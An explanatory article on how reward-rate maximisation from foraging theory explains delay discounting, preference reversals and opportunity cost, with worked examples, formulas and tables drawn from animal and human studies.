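# Reward-rate accounts of intertemporal choice: opportunity cost as an explanation of delay preference

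## Choosing between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later

Intertemporal choices are decisions between outcomes that arrive at different times. A person might choose between $4,000 now and $8,000 in a year, and a pigeon might choose between pecking one key for a little food at once and another for more food four seconds later. Researchers call these the smaller-sooner (SS) and larger-later (LL) options. People and animals often take the SS option even when waiting would leave them with more. Economists and psychologists usually describe this with a discount curve, which shows the value of a reward falling as the delay to it increases. Reward-rate accounts, which grew out of the study of foraging animals, start from the fact that a chooser waiting for one reward could have used that time to earn others. On these accounts, the discount curve is a by-product of maximizing reward per unit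 of time.

### What a delayed reward is worth now

A single choice between $4,000 now and $8,000 later shows which offer a person prefers, but not by how much. To find that out, experimenters change one amount until the person has no preference between the offers. In *Evaluating Future Thinking Priming Effects on Delay Discounting Among Young Adult Drinkers*, participants first chose between $4,000 now and a hypothetical $8,000 in one month. Those who chose to wait were next offered $6,000 now or the same $8,000, and those who took the money were offered $2,000 now. The adjustments shrank over eight choices as the immediate offer approached the sum that the participant valued as much as the delayed $8,000. The experimenters then repeated the procedure for delays of six months, one year, two years and four years.

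The immediate sum at which the choices settle is the subjective value of the delayed reward. If a participant is indifferent between $6,000 now and $8,000 in a year, the subjective value of the delayed $8,000 is $6,000, or 0.75 of the full amount. Plotting that fraction against delay gives the discount function, D(t).

Sutlief, Walters and colleagues, in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, use the same two definitions but caution that a chooser need not calculate subjective value. It might compare reward rates or follow some other rule, and an observer could still convert its choices into equivalent immediate rewards and fit a discount curve to them. A discount curve in the data is therefore weak evidence that the chooser computes discounted values.

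### Samuelson's exponential curve

The standard curve in economics comes from a five-page article that Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Earlier economists had put impatience down to a mixture of motives, among them the uncertainty of life, the pain of self-denial and a poor ability to imagine future wants. Samuelson, as Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, recount, compressed all of these into one number. In its simplest form the function is

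D(t) = δ^t

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of value that survives each unit of delay. It is compound interest run backwards.

Samuelson had little faith in his discounted-utility model as psychology. He mainly wanted a way to measure utility, and Fievet's *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* treats the theory of choice over time as a side effect of that project. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of utilities, in a passage quoted in *Rationalizing Decision-Making* (Namboodiri, Mihalas and Shuler, 2014). Economists adopted the model anyway, and it gained standing in 1960 when Tjalling Koopmans derived it from a short list of axioms.

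The exponential curve has one property that matters for everything that follows: adding the same delay to both options never changes their ranking. Take a chooser for whom each day of delay removes a tenth of a reward's value, so that δ = 0.9. Offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow, this person values the second at 110 × 0.9 = $99 and takes the $100. Now put 30 days in front of both offers. The $100 is worth 100 × 0.9^30 = $4.24, and the $110 is worth 110 × 0.9^31 = $4.20. Both values have collapsed, but by the same factor, so the $100 still wins. For any SS reward A at delay t and LL reward B that arrives d later, the ratio of the two values is

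Aδ^t / Bδ^(t+d) = A / (Bδ^d)

and t has dropped out. A more patient chooser, with δ = 0.95, would take the $110 at both distances.

Many economists came to treat this constancy as part of rational choice. In *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie gives one reason for doing so. Any other function, except a straight line, produces value curves that sometimes cross merely because time has passed, and a trader could exploit someone with such preferences by buying from her whenever her valuation dipped.

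### Reversals and the hyperbola

People do not behave this way. Frederick and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. This switch from SS to LL when the same delay is added to both options is called a preference reversal, and no value of δ can produce it.

In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) gave six pigeons a choice between two keys. Pecking the green key gave 2 seconds of access to food after a delay of D seconds, and pecking the white key gave 4 seconds of access after D + 4 seconds. When D was 0.01 seconds, all six birds preferred the smaller, earlier reward. As the experimenters lengthened D, up to 12 seconds, every bird switched to the larger, later one. The switch occurred when D was between 0.01 and 8 seconds.

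When D went back to a hundredth of a second, four birds returned to the small meal but two kept choosing the large one, although a fixed curve would give the same choice at the same delays. Each trial lasted 60 seconds whichever key the bird pecked, so a bird that chose the small meal saved no time and got half as much time at the food per minute. Any account on which animals maximise their rate of reward has to explain why birds still chose the small meal.

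The curve that psychologists settled on has its roots in a 1967 finding that animals' preference for delayed food was inversely proportional to the delay. Economists had got partway there already. R. H. Strotz, whose work Ainslie (1975) discusses in *Specious Reward*, had noticed that people change their preferences as time passes even when they have learned nothing new, and had drawn a curve that falls fast over short delays and slowly over long ones. Ainslie recast the inverse relation as a discount function, 1/t. Taken literally, that makes an immediate reward infinitely valuable. The form now in general use, associated with the psychologist James Mazur, avoids the problem:

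D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

The reward keeps its full value at zero delay and loses half of it at a delay of 1/k. The parameter k measures how steeply value falls with delay, and researchers estimate it by fitting the curve to a chooser's indifference points. The table applies both functions to the $100 and $110 offers, with δ = 0.9 per day for the exponential and k = 0.2 per day for the hyperbola.

| Function | Delays to the two rewards | Value of $100 | Value of $110 | Choice |
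|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0 and 1 day | $100.00 | $99.00 | SS |
| Exponential | 30 and 31 days | $4.24 | $4.20 | SS |
| Hyperbolic | 0 and 1 day | $100.00 | $91.67 | SS |
| Hyperbolic | 30 and 31 days | $14.29 | $15.28 | LL |

The hyperbolic chooser switches to the larger, later reward when the smaller one is five days away. One more day is a large addition to a short wait, so it lowers the later reward's value considerably. After a month's wait, another day hardly matters, and the extra $10 decides the choice.

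Mazur also had a sharper way of telling the curves apart, which does not depend on catching an animal in a reversal. The experimenter holds the delay to one reward constant and repeatedly raises or lowers the delay to the other until the animal chooses the two about equally often. Repeating this with different fixed delays gives a line showing how long a wait for the large reward matches each wait for the small one. On the hyperbola, the condition for indifference between a small reward A at delay t_S and a large reward B at delay t_L rearranges to

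t_L = (B/A) × t_S + (B/A − 1)/k

so the slope of the line is the ratio of the two rewards. If the large reward is twice the small one, an animal that waits one more second for the small reward should tolerate two more for the large. On an exponential curve the slope is 1 whatever the amounts. Mazur and Biondi (2009), in *Delay-amount tradeoffs in choices by pigeons and rats*, ran the test with one food reward against two, one against three, and three against two. The slopes rose with the ratio in both species, as the hyperbola requires. The intercepts suggested that rewards lose value with delay four or five times more slowly for rats than for pigeons.

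Much of the evidence on people comes from questionnaires. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked subjects how much money they would need after a delay to match $15 now. Frederick and colleagues report median answers of $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. An exponential curve through the one-month answer predicts about $474 after a year and more than $14 quadrillion after ten years. A hyperbola through the same point predicts $75 and $615, which are still too high but much closer to the median answers.

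Falling discount rates in a questionnaire like Thaler's could come entirely from the length of the interval rather than its distance from the present. Daniel Read found in 2001 that people discounted more in total over two years when they judged the period as three eight-month stretches than when they judged it whole, and that the rate for the last stretch was about the same as for the first. Reversals are harder to explain by interval length, because the gap between the two rewards is the same whether they are near or far away.

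### Size and sign

Both functions multiply every reward by a fraction that depends only on the delay, but in practice the fraction also depends on what the reward is.

The magnitude effect is the finding that people appear to discount larger rewards less steeply than smaller ones. In another set of Thaler's questions, respondents were on average indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, between $250 now and $350 in a year, and between $3,000 now and $4,000 in a year. The hyperbola's k therefore falls from 3 per year to 0.4 and then to 0.33. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* reports that the effect appears consistently with money, in both computerised tasks and questionnaires.

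People appear to discount gains more steeply than losses of the same size, which is called the sign effect. Thaler asked subjects to imagine a traffic ticket and state how much they would pay if they could put off payment by three months, a year or three years. Their answers implied much lower discount rates than the answers to his comparable questions about winning money. In many later studies, a substantial share of people preferred to take a loss at once rather than postpone it, the opposite of what either discount curve predicts.

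People who show these two effects do not seem to regard them as errors. Frederick and colleagues describe an experiment in which the magnitude effect was larger when the same people judged a small and a large sum in close succession than when they judged them separately. People who thought the same discount rate should apply to both sums would presumably bring their answers closer together when they saw them side by side.

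### What else the time could bring

Namboodiri and colleagues mention the choice between a nearby coffee shop and a better one farther away. The choice depends on how much the customer likes good coffee and on what they would otherwise do with the extra ten minutes of travel. Economists call the value of that forgone alternative an opportunity cost.

An invented example shows how far opportunity cost can go towards explaining impatience. A client offers a courier a choice between a half-hour job for $25 and a two-hour job for $40. She works an eight-hour day and fills the rest of it with ordinary deliveries. On a busy day, deliveries bring in $30 an hour, so she would earn 25 + 7.5 × 30 = $250 with the short job and 40 + 6 × 30 = $220 with the long one. She takes the smaller, sooner payment. On a slow day, when deliveries bring in only $6 an hour, the totals are $70 and $76, and she takes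 the larger, later payment.

Her reward rate is her earnings for the day divided by all the hours in it, and on both days she picks the job that makes it higher. Her attitude to delay is the same on both days, but an hour and a half costs her $45 on the busy day and $9 on the slow one. An observer who saw only the two offers and her choice might wrongly conclude that she was more impatient on the busy day.

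The courier cannot do other work during the long job, but someone waiting a year for a cheque can keep earning, so it is less obvious what they give up by waiting. The opportunity-cost explanation therefore needs more defence for choices about money than for an animal waiting at a feeder.

Accounts differ on whether the discount curve is a property of the chooser or a consequence of what else the chooser could do with the time. Most research has taken the first view, treating k as a measure of a person's or animal's patience that stays the same across settings. Namboodiri and colleagues object that a well-fitting curve doesn't explain why animals discount delayed rewards, or why an animal discounts as steeply as it does in a particular environment. If the second view is right, k should change with the environment, even when the chooser and the two offers stay the same.

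## How reward rate puts a price on waiting

The courier could put a price on her time because she knew what ordinary deliveries paid. Behavioural ecologists worked out a general version of her calculation for foraging animals in optimal foraging theory, which owes much to Eric Charnov's work in the 1970s and to a later textbook by David Stephens and John Krebs. A bird that spends three minutes getting a snail out of its shell cannot spend those minutes looking for beetles, so whether the snail is worth eating depends on how many beetles there are to find.

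### The forager's rate equation

Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways*, lists the assumptions of the standard "prey model". The forager maximises its long-term average rate of net energy intake. It encounters prey one at a time and at random, and it cannot search while handling prey. Each type of prey has an energy value, a handling time and an encounter rate. Skipping an item takes no time or energy. The forager already knows all of these values. The last assumption is strong, because a real animal has to estimate its rates from experience.

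Suppose the forager meets prey of type i on average f_i times per minute of searching, and that each item yields reward r_i and takes t_i minutes to handle. A minute of searching then leads to Σ f_i r_i of reward and Σ f_i t_i minutes of handling. Sutlief and colleagues also allow the forager to earn something while it searches, at a rate ρ_d. Total reward divided by total time is the global reward rate:

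ρ_g = (Σ f_i r_i + ρ_d) / (Σ f_i t_i + 1)

The 1 in the denominator is the minute of searching.

To judge one kind of offer, it helps to separate it from everything else the forager does. Let r and t be the reward and time of that offer. Let R_out be the average reward that the forager earns elsewhere for each time it takes the offer, and T_out the average time it spends earning it. Dividing the top and bottom of the equation by the offer's encounter rate gives

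ρ_g = (r + R_out) / (t + T_out)

A hypothetical bird finds, on average, one snail and one beetle in every five minutes of searching. A snail provides 6 units of energy and takes three minutes to eat, and a beetle provides 10 units and takes two. Between finishing one snail and starting the next, the bird spends an average of five minutes searching and two minutes eating beetles, which provide 10 units. For snails, T_out is therefore 7 minutes and R_out is 10 units. The bird's global rate is (6 + 10)/(3 + 7), or 1.6 units a minute.

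### Taking or leaving a single offer

Ecologists first applied the equation to take-or-leave decisions, in which the animal accepts or skips one offer and then carries on as before. The outside rate, ρ_out = R_out/T_out, is what the animal would earn if it always skipped the offer. The global rate when it always accepts is an average of the offer's own rate and the outside rate, weighted by the time that goes to each:

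ρ_g = w × (r/t) + (1 − w) × ρ_out, where w = t/(t + T_out)

An average of two numbers lies between them. Accepting the offer therefore raises the animal's overall rate above ρ_out if r/t is greater than ρ_out, and lowers it if r/t is smaller. So a rate maximiser should accept whenever

r/t > ρ_out

A snail yields 6/3 = 2 units a minute, while a bird that ate only beetles would get 10/7, or about 1.43, so the bird should eat snails. If beetles became common enough to turn up every two minutes of searching, eating only beetles would yield 2.5 units a minute, and the bird should ignore snails even though they are as nutritious as before.

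Whether snails are worth eating doesn't depend on how common they are. Suppose the bird also finds ants, which each provide 1 unit and take a minute to eat. It already gets 1.6 units a minute from snails and beetles, so eating an ant lowers its average. If it met one ant per minute of searching and ate them all, its rate would fall to 1.4. Ants would still not be worth eating if they were ten times as common. The prey model therefore implies that a forager should either always take a given type of prey or never take it, which Stephens calls the zero-one rule.

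With several types of prey, the outside rate for each depends on which of the others the animal eats. Sutlief and colleagues handle this by starting with a forager that accepts everything and removing, one at a time, the types that yield less than the rest of its diet. In the example, this removes ants and keeps snails. Foraging theorists often state the rule using the best global rate the animal can achieve. This gives the same decisions, but unlike the outside rate, the best global rate depends on whether the animal takes the offer, which makes the rule circular.

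### The formula for a delayed reward

To connect reward rate with discounting, we need the subjective value that a rate maximiser would place on a delayed reward. Call it v, and suppose the chooser receives v on the spot each time the offer comes up, instead of spending time t to get r. Each cycle now lasts only T_out and yields v + R_out. For the two arrangements to be equally good, they must produce the same global rate:

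(v + R_out) / T_out = ρ_g

which rearranges to v = ρ_g T_out − R_out. The definition of ρ_g also implies that r + R_out = ρ_g t + ρ_g T_out. Combining the two gives

v = r − ρ_g t

The subjective value v of a delayed reward is its size minus what the chooser earns, on average, in the same amount of time t. The chooser gives up this amount by waiting, and it equals the global reward rate (the average reward per second) multiplied by t. Since that rate falls as t increases, plotting v against t gives a curve, and the next section derives its shape.

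The formula goes back to the mathematician John McNamara's *Optimal patch use in a stochastic environment* (1982). Fawcett, McNamara and Houston, in *When is it adaptive to be patient?*, reach it in 2012 from an assumption about evolution. They suppose that natural selection acts on the total reward an animal has collected by some final time T. An animal that waits D for a reward R, and then forages at a rate γ for the time that remains, collects

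R + γ(T − D)

The term γT is the same for every option, so the animal does best by choosing the option with the largest R − γD. The full model also multiplies R by a declining exponential to account for a constant risk that a competitor or predator interrupts the wait. Without this risk, waiting lowers an option's value only because the animal could have spent the time foraging elsewhere.

The meaning of γ depends on how often the animal will face the choice. If it faces the choice only once, γ is a background rate that the animal's decision cannot change. If the same choice keeps coming round, γ is the long-run rate that the animal's own decisions produce. It may seem odd to subtract a cost that depends on the decision one is trying to make, but Fawcett and colleagues prove that it works. Let a pattern of behaviour u yield reward R(u) in time D(u) on each cycle. At the behaviour u* that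 maximises R(u)/D(u), the derivative of the ratio is zero, which requires

R′(u*) D(u*) = R(u*) D′(u*)

If we write γ* for the best rate, R(u*)/D(u*), and divide through by D(u*), the condition becomes R′(u*) − γ*D′(u*) = 0. This is also the condition for maximising R(u) − γ*D(u) with γ* held fixed. An animal that maximised its reward minus γ* for every second spent would therefore settle on the same behaviour as one that maximised its rate directly.

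### Opportunity cost and apportionment cost

When the choice is repeated, McNamara's formula has the awkward feature that the reward r appears twice, once openly and once inside ρ_g. In an example from Sutlief and colleagues, r = 4, t = 4, R_out = 0.7 and T_out = 3. If the times are read as seconds, the global rate is 4.7/7, or 0.67 a second, so the opportunity cost of the four seconds is 2.69 and the offer is worth 1.31. If the reward doubles to 8 and everything else stays the same, the opportunity cost of the same four seconds almost doubles, to 4.97, even though what the chooser could earn elsewhere has not changed.

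Substituting the definition of ρ_g into the formula removes the overlap:

v = (r − ρ_out t) × T_out / (T_out + t)

The amount subtracted in the first bracket, ρ_out t, is the opportunity cost of time. In the example the outside rate is 0.7/3 = 0.233 a second, so four seconds have an opportunity cost of 0.93, and subtracting it leaves 3.07. The fraction that follows is the share of the whole cycle that the chooser spends outside the offer. Here it is 3/7, which reduces 3.07 to 1.31. Sutlief and colleagues call this reduction of 1.75 the apportionment cost. It equals t × (ρ_g − ρ_out) and arises because accepting the offer changes how the chooser's total time is divided.

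Waiting forgoes more than the reward available elsewhere, because the immediate reward is also on offer every time round. Someone who takes 1.31 at once saves four seconds, enough to go round the three-second outside cycle another one and a third times. Those extra rounds bring in 4/3 × 0.7 = 0.93 from outside, which is the opportunity cost. They also bring the chooser back to the immediate reward another one and a third times, which is worth 4/3 × 1.31 = 1.75. This value of getting back sooner to the next offer is the apportionment cost.

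Changing only the outside reward raises one of the two costs and lowers the other. The offer below is still 4 units after four seconds, with three seconds spent outside it.

| Outside reward, R_out | Outside rate | Global rate if accepted | Opportunity cost | Apportionment cost | Subjective value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 | 2.29 | 1.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1.75 | 1.31 |
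| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 1.50 | 1.21 | 6.00 | −1.14 | −0.86 |

When the chooser can earn nothing outside the offer, the opportunity cost is zero, but the wait still removes more than half of the reward's value. This matters for laboratory work, where animals often get no food between trials. When the outside rate equals the offer's own rate of 1 a second, accepting and skipping are equally good, and opportunity cost accounts for all of the value lost to waiting. At higher outside rates, the apportionment cost is negative and so is the offer's value. A chooser in the last row should be willing to give up as much as 0.86 in reward to avoid having to take the offer.

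If the time outside (T_out) rises from 3 to 30 seconds while the outside rate stays at 0.233, the opportunity cost remains 0.93, but the apportionment cost drops to 0.36 and the offer's value rises to 2.71. The offer takes up only four seconds of a 34-second cycle, so shortening it would not make offers much more frequent.

One reviewer of Sutlief and colleagues' paper at *eLife*, which publishes its reviewers' reports, objected to the split. The reviewer followed the arithmetic but could not see why apportionment cost was useful. The reviewer also noted that apportionment cost, written as a subtraction, contains the opportunity cost, which seemed odd in a formula meant to separate terms that had depended on one another.

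Sutlief and colleagues responded by defining apportionment cost in words, as the average difference in reward between a policy of taking the offer and a policy of not taking it, over a time equal to the offer's duration. They also argued that the rewritten formula does express value in terms of quantities that can vary separately, namely the reward and time of the offer and the reward and time outside it. But they accepted that the opportunity-cost and scaling terms are not independent of each other, because both contain T_out. Another reviewer, reading the revised version, still found apportionment cost "hard to intuit" and thought the scaling fraction was the part that mattered.

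The reviewers have the stronger argument about the two costs. In the table, raising the outside reward increases the opportunity cost and reduces the apportionment cost, while doubling the reward on offer increases only the apportionment cost. Together they make up the total cost of waiting, and a chooser cannot change its outside earnings without changing both. The account makes the same predictions however this total is divided, because both versions of the formula give the same value for every offer. The rewritten version is useful mainly because it shows that the amount of time spent outside an offer matters, as well as the rate of reward there.

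### When the larger, later reward pays

A choice between an SS and an LL option needs a rule of its own. Taking LL instead of SS adds some reward to each cycle and also some time. The global rate with LL is therefore an average of the global rate with SS and the rate earned on the addition,

(r_LL − r_SS) / (t_LL − t_SS)

If the chooser earns more per second during the extra time LL takes than their global rate with SS, switching to LL raises the global rate. The new global rate is still below the rate earned during the extra time, so comparing that rate with either global rate leads to the same choice. Sutlief and colleagues use the higher of the two global rates, the best attainable ρ_g. Under their rule, the chooser takes LL if the extra reward divided by the extra time exceeds ρ_g, and SS if it is less.

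The courier's decision has the same form, but she faced it only once, so she could use the going rate for deliveries. The extra hour and a half on the long job paid $10 an hour, which was less than deliveries paid on a busy day and more than they paid on a slow one.

Sutlief and colleagues consider a repeated choice between a smaller, sooner reward (SS) of 2.5 units after 2.5 seconds and a larger, later reward (LL) of 5 units after 8.5 seconds. After either reward, the chooser spends six seconds elsewhere before choosing again. LL offers an extra 2.5 units for an extra six seconds, or 0.417 units a second. If the time elsewhere brings no reward, a cycle with SS yields 2.5 units in 8.5 seconds, or 0.294 a second, and a cycle with LL yields 5 units in 14.5 seconds, or 0.345 a second. LL is therefore better, even though SS yields 1 unit a second and LL only 0.588 when the time elsewhere is left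 out.

As the outside reward grows, both global rates rise, but the rate with SS rises faster because its cycles are shorter. The two are equal when

(2.5 + R_out) / 8.5 = (5 + R_out) / 14.5

which gives R_out = 1.04, or an outside rate of about 0.174 a second. Both global rates are then 0.417, the same as the rate on the extra time. Above that point the rate maximiser should switch to SS.

| Outside rate | Global rate with SS | Global rate with LL | Better of the two | LL offered alone | SS offered alone |
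|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.294 | 0.345 | LL | take | take |
| 0.174 | 0.417 | 0.417 | equal | take | take |
| 0.4 | 0.576 | 0.510 | SS | take | take |
| 0.8 | 0.859 | 0.676 | SS | leave | take |
| 1.3 | 1.212 | 0.883 | SS | leave | leave |

In describing this example, Sutlief and colleagues at one point give the threshold for the global rate as the difference between the two options' own reward rates, which is 0.412. The rule they derive instead divides the extra reward by the extra time, which gives 0.417, and the two values are close only by coincidence.

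The last two columns follow from the take-or-leave rule. LL is worth accepting on its own until the outside rate reaches 0.588, more than three times the rate at which it stops being the better choice against SS. At an outside rate of 0.4, an animal should accept LL when nothing else is on offer and turn it down when SS is also available. Both decisions maximise the same rate, though together they could look inconsistent to an observer. The rule does not establish whether real animals make both decisions well, and most of the evidence for excessive impatience comes from choices between two offers.

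The length of the gap between choices can also determine which option is better, even if the chooser earns nothing during it. With a six-second gap LL is better, as the table shows, but its advantage disappears when the gap shrinks to 3.5 seconds. With a two-second gap, SS yields 2.5 units every 4.5 seconds, or 0.556 a second, and LL yields 5 units every 10.5 seconds, or 0.476 a second, so the chooser should take SS even though waiting gives up no other income. Fawcett and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which a new choice begins as soon as the reward arrives and nothing interrupts the wait. The animal should then take the option with the higher reward per second of delay, which here is SS.

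Repetition can also reverse which option is better. Suppose the outside rate is 0.2 units a second. If the choice will never recur, waiting the extra six seconds for LL gives up 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 units and gains 2.5, so the animal should wait. If the choice recurs after every six seconds outside, the global rates are 0.435 with SS and 0.428 with LL, so the animal should take SS. The answer changes because taking SS now also brings the next choice six seconds sooner, and with it another chance to earn 2.5 units in 2.5 seconds. For outside rates between 0.174 and 0.417, an experimenter therefore cannot tell whether taking SS is a mistake without knowing whether the animal is treating the choice as one of a series.

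## Why a rate maximiser seems to discount hyperbolically

If we divide the rate maximiser's subjective value, (r − ρ_out t) × T_out/(T_out + t), by r, we get the discount function that an observer would infer from its choices:

D(t) = (1 − ρ_out t/r) / (1 + t/T_out)

If the chooser earns nothing outside the offer, ρ_out is zero and this becomes

D(t) = 1/(1 + t/T_out)

This is Mazur's hyperbola with k = 1/T_out. A rate-maximising pigeon that spends 20 seconds without food between one choice and the next would appear to have a k of 0.05 per second, but the same pigeon would appear to have a k of 0.2 per second if that gap were five seconds. A reward loses half its value when the wait for it equals T_out, because such a wait doubles the length of the cycle and so halves the rate of reward.

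Foraging theorists had already noticed that rate maximisation resembles hyperbolic discounting. Namboodiri and colleagues trace the resemblance to the rule of choosing the option with the largest r/(ITI + t), where r is the reward, t is the delay and ITI is a fixed interval between trials. They describe this rule as the first explanation that did not attribute the loss of value with delay to an innate discount function.

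The derivation also gives a meaning to the 1 in Mazur's denominator. Sutlief and colleagues quote a remark from a 2015 article, based on an interview with Ainslie, that "it never became fully clear how to interpret this 1". For a rate maximiser, 1 + t/T_out is the length of the whole cycle in units of outside time, and the 1 is the outside time.

If k is 1/T_out, then it describes the chooser's surroundings, and a low k is not evidence of a patient character. In *Self-control*, Suter, Radford and Houston make a related point about tests that credit animals with more self-control the longer they wait for a larger meal. In their foraging model, waiting longer does not always increase fitness, so they propose scoring animals by how close their waiting times come to the model's prediction.

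However, an animal's surroundings may not fully explain its k. Mazur and Biondi's results implied that k was four or five times larger for pigeons than for rats. For 1/T_out to explain that difference, the rats would have to have spent four or five times as long outside each choice as the pigeons, or behaved as if they had.

### Outside time, outside reward and the fitted k

The table shows the discount function for a reward of 5 units in three settings. In the third setting, the chooser earns 1 unit during its five seconds outside, so ρ_out is 0.2 units per second.

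| Delay (seconds) | 20 s outside, no reward | 5 s outside, no reward | 5 s outside, 1 unit of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 0.33 | 0.11 | −0.07 |

More time outside flattens the discount curve, because a given wait then makes up a smaller share of the cycle. Outside reward steepens the curve, because each second of waiting then also has an opportunity cost.

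In the last column, the value reaches zero at a delay of 25 seconds, because the chooser could have earned the same 5 units outside in that time. At longer delays, the chooser should skip the reward if it can. Mazur's hyperbola never reaches zero, so it cannot predict when an animal will turn down food that requires only waiting.

The value does not keep falling without limit. We can rewrite the function as

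D(t) = (1 + R_out/r) / (1 + t/T_out) − R_out/r

which is the hyperbola from the middle column, stretched and then moved down. At very long delays it levels off at −R_out/r, or −0.2 in the example, which means that the chooser would give up at most 1 unit to avoid the wait. It earns 1 unit outside on each cycle, so paying that much every time would leave it with nothing, and an endless wait would do the same.

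Now suppose that a researcher overlooks the outside reward and fits Mazur's function to these values. The k that reproduces a subjective value v at delay t is (r/v − 1)/t. For a rate maximiser, this works out as

k = 1/T_out + ρ_out/v

The second term is the opportunity cost. The hyperbola has no separate parameter for it, so it becomes part of the fitted k. In the last column of the table, the fitted k would be 0.3 at five seconds, 0.4 at ten and 1.2 at twenty, although 1/T_out is 0.2 throughout. Sutlief and colleagues point out that many animal experiments present several pairs of options in one session. The food an animal earns from the other pairs counts as outside reward, so a hyperbola fitted to its choices should be steeper than the time between choices alone would make it.

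The same equation can be tested with questionnaires that fix the immediate sum and ask for a matching delayed one. Because v stays constant, the fitted k should too, and the matching sum should rise in a straight line with delay. But the median answers to Thaler's $15 question imply a k that falls from 4 per year for a delay of one month to 2.3 for one year and less than 0.6 for ten years. No fixed outside time and outside rate would produce that fall, so the rate account does no better here than Mazur's hyperbola.

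The opportunity cost disappears if the chooser can keep earning at the outside rate during the wait. Sutlief and colleagues show that the discount function is then 1/(1 + t/T_out) again, even though the outside rate is not zero. This result assumes that the next offer cannot come until the delayed reward has arrived. If offers keep coming on their usual schedule, as they might for someone expecting a cheque, the chooser loses nothing by waiting, and a rate maximiser should not discount the reward at all.

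An *eLife* reviewer objected that many discounting studies take steps to separate time preference from opportunity cost, and that animal researchers use rate maximisation as a baseline for measuring any further discounting. Sutlief and colleagues replied that removing the opportunity cost is not enough, because a rate maximiser still produces a hyperbola when outside reward is zero. They are right about the shape of the curve, but they also accept that people and animals discount more steeply than a rate maximiser would, and comparing behaviour with the baseline reveals this excess.

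Seinstra and colleagues (2017) found that the more hyperbolically people discounted, the more they maximised their reward rate, however the experimenters framed the choice. They suggest that evolution may have favoured hyperbolic discounting because it helps to maximise reward rate. The correlation is consistent with that, but people could also earn a high rate by applying a hyperbolic rule without keeping track of reward rates.

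### Why adding the same delay can reverse a choice

A rate maximiser can also show the preference reversals that led psychologists to adopt the hyperbola. Consider again the repeated choice between 2.5 units after 2.5 seconds (SS) and 5 units after 8.5 seconds (LL). With two seconds outside and no outside reward, SS gives the higher rate, 0.556 units a second against 0.476. If the experimenter adds three seconds to both delays on every trial, the rates become

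SS: 2.5/(5.5 + 2) = 0.333
LL: 5/(11.5 + 2) = 0.370

and the chooser should take LL.

LL offers 2.5 more units for six more seconds in both conditions. With the short delays, a chooser taking SS earns 0.556 units a second, so six seconds are worth 3.33 units, more than the extra reward. With the longer delays, SS earns only 0.333 units a second. This lowers the value of the chooser's time, so six seconds are worth 2 units, less than the extra reward. The two options are equally good when the added delay is 1.5 seconds, because both then yield 0.417 units a second, the same as the rate on the extra six seconds.

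Outside reward makes the reversal come later because it keeps the opportunity cost of time higher. If the chooser earns 0.4 units in the two seconds outside, it should switch to LL only when the added delay exceeds about 2.5 seconds. When the added delay exceeds 10 seconds, SS has a negative value, and the chooser should skip it if it comes alone. Beyond 16.5 seconds, LL has a negative value too. The chooser should still prefer LL to SS if it must take one, but it would do better to skip both.

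*In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone* says it is unclear whether researchers can predict when a reversal will occur, and notes that earlier tests of the hyperbolic model's predictions had failed. The rate account predicts exactly when a reversal will occur on a given schedule, since the experimenter sets all the times and rewards in the calculation. As Sutlief and colleagues argue, a reversal is not in itself a sign of irrational choice, but one at a delay other than the predicted one would be.

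The explanation works only if the added delay lengthens every cycle. If an experimenter inserts a single long-delay trial into a session of short-delay ones, time is still worth 0.556 a second, so the chooser should take SS on that trial as well. For the same reason, the account does not directly explain the reversal between $100 and $110 a day later. If the choice comes up once, an extra day of waiting has the same opportunity cost next month as it does today.

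It also does not explain the reversals in Ainslie and Herrnstein's pigeons, because LL gave the higher rate at every delay in their fixed-length trials. To predict that those birds would sometimes choose SS, a rate account must include the assumption that they neglected some of the time after the food.

Fawcett and colleagues show that a one-off choice can produce a reversal in the opposite direction. They compare a smaller-sooner reward (SS) of 1 unit after a delay of 1 with a larger-later reward (LL) of 11 units after a delay of 10, and assume a constant risk of interruption of 0.1 per unit of time. If the choice repeats indefinitely, the animal should take SS at first and switch to LL once the delay added to both options exceeds about 1.6. If the choice comes up once and the animal can earn 0.1 per unit of time afterwards, it should start with LL and switch to SS once the added delay exceeds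 about 12.5. With delays that long, it will probably lose either reward before collecting it, so it does best to choose the shorter wait and return to foraging sooner. Experiments usually find a switch from SS to LL, which fits the repeated case.

### Asking again partway through the wait

In the reversals so far, the chooser faces different delays in different conditions. Writers often describe a different kind of reversal, in which a person plans to hold out for the larger reward, then gives in as the smaller one comes close. *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints*, for example, illustrates preference reversal with a small reward that is worth less than a large one at first but more as it draws near.

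We can test whether a rate maximiser would do this by adding a second choice to the condition with three added seconds and no outside reward. The chooser first picks LL. Three seconds later, the experimenter lets it choose again. SS is now 2.5 seconds away and LL is 8.5 seconds away, as in the original short-delay condition. The table compares the rate maximiser with a chooser that applies Mazur's hyperbola to the remaining delay, using a fixed k of 0.5 per second.

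| When the chooser decides | Seconds to SS and LL | Global rate with SS / LL | Rate maximiser | Hyperbolic value of SS / LL | Hyperbolic chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a short-delay trial | 2.5 and 8.5 | 0.556 / 0.476 | SS | 1.11 / 0.95 | SS |
| Start of a trial with 3 s added | 5.5 and 11.5 | 0.333 / 0.370 | LL | 0.67 / 0.74 | LL |
| Three seconds into that trial | 2.5 and 8.5 | 0.333 / 0.370 | LL | 1.11 / 0.95 | SS |

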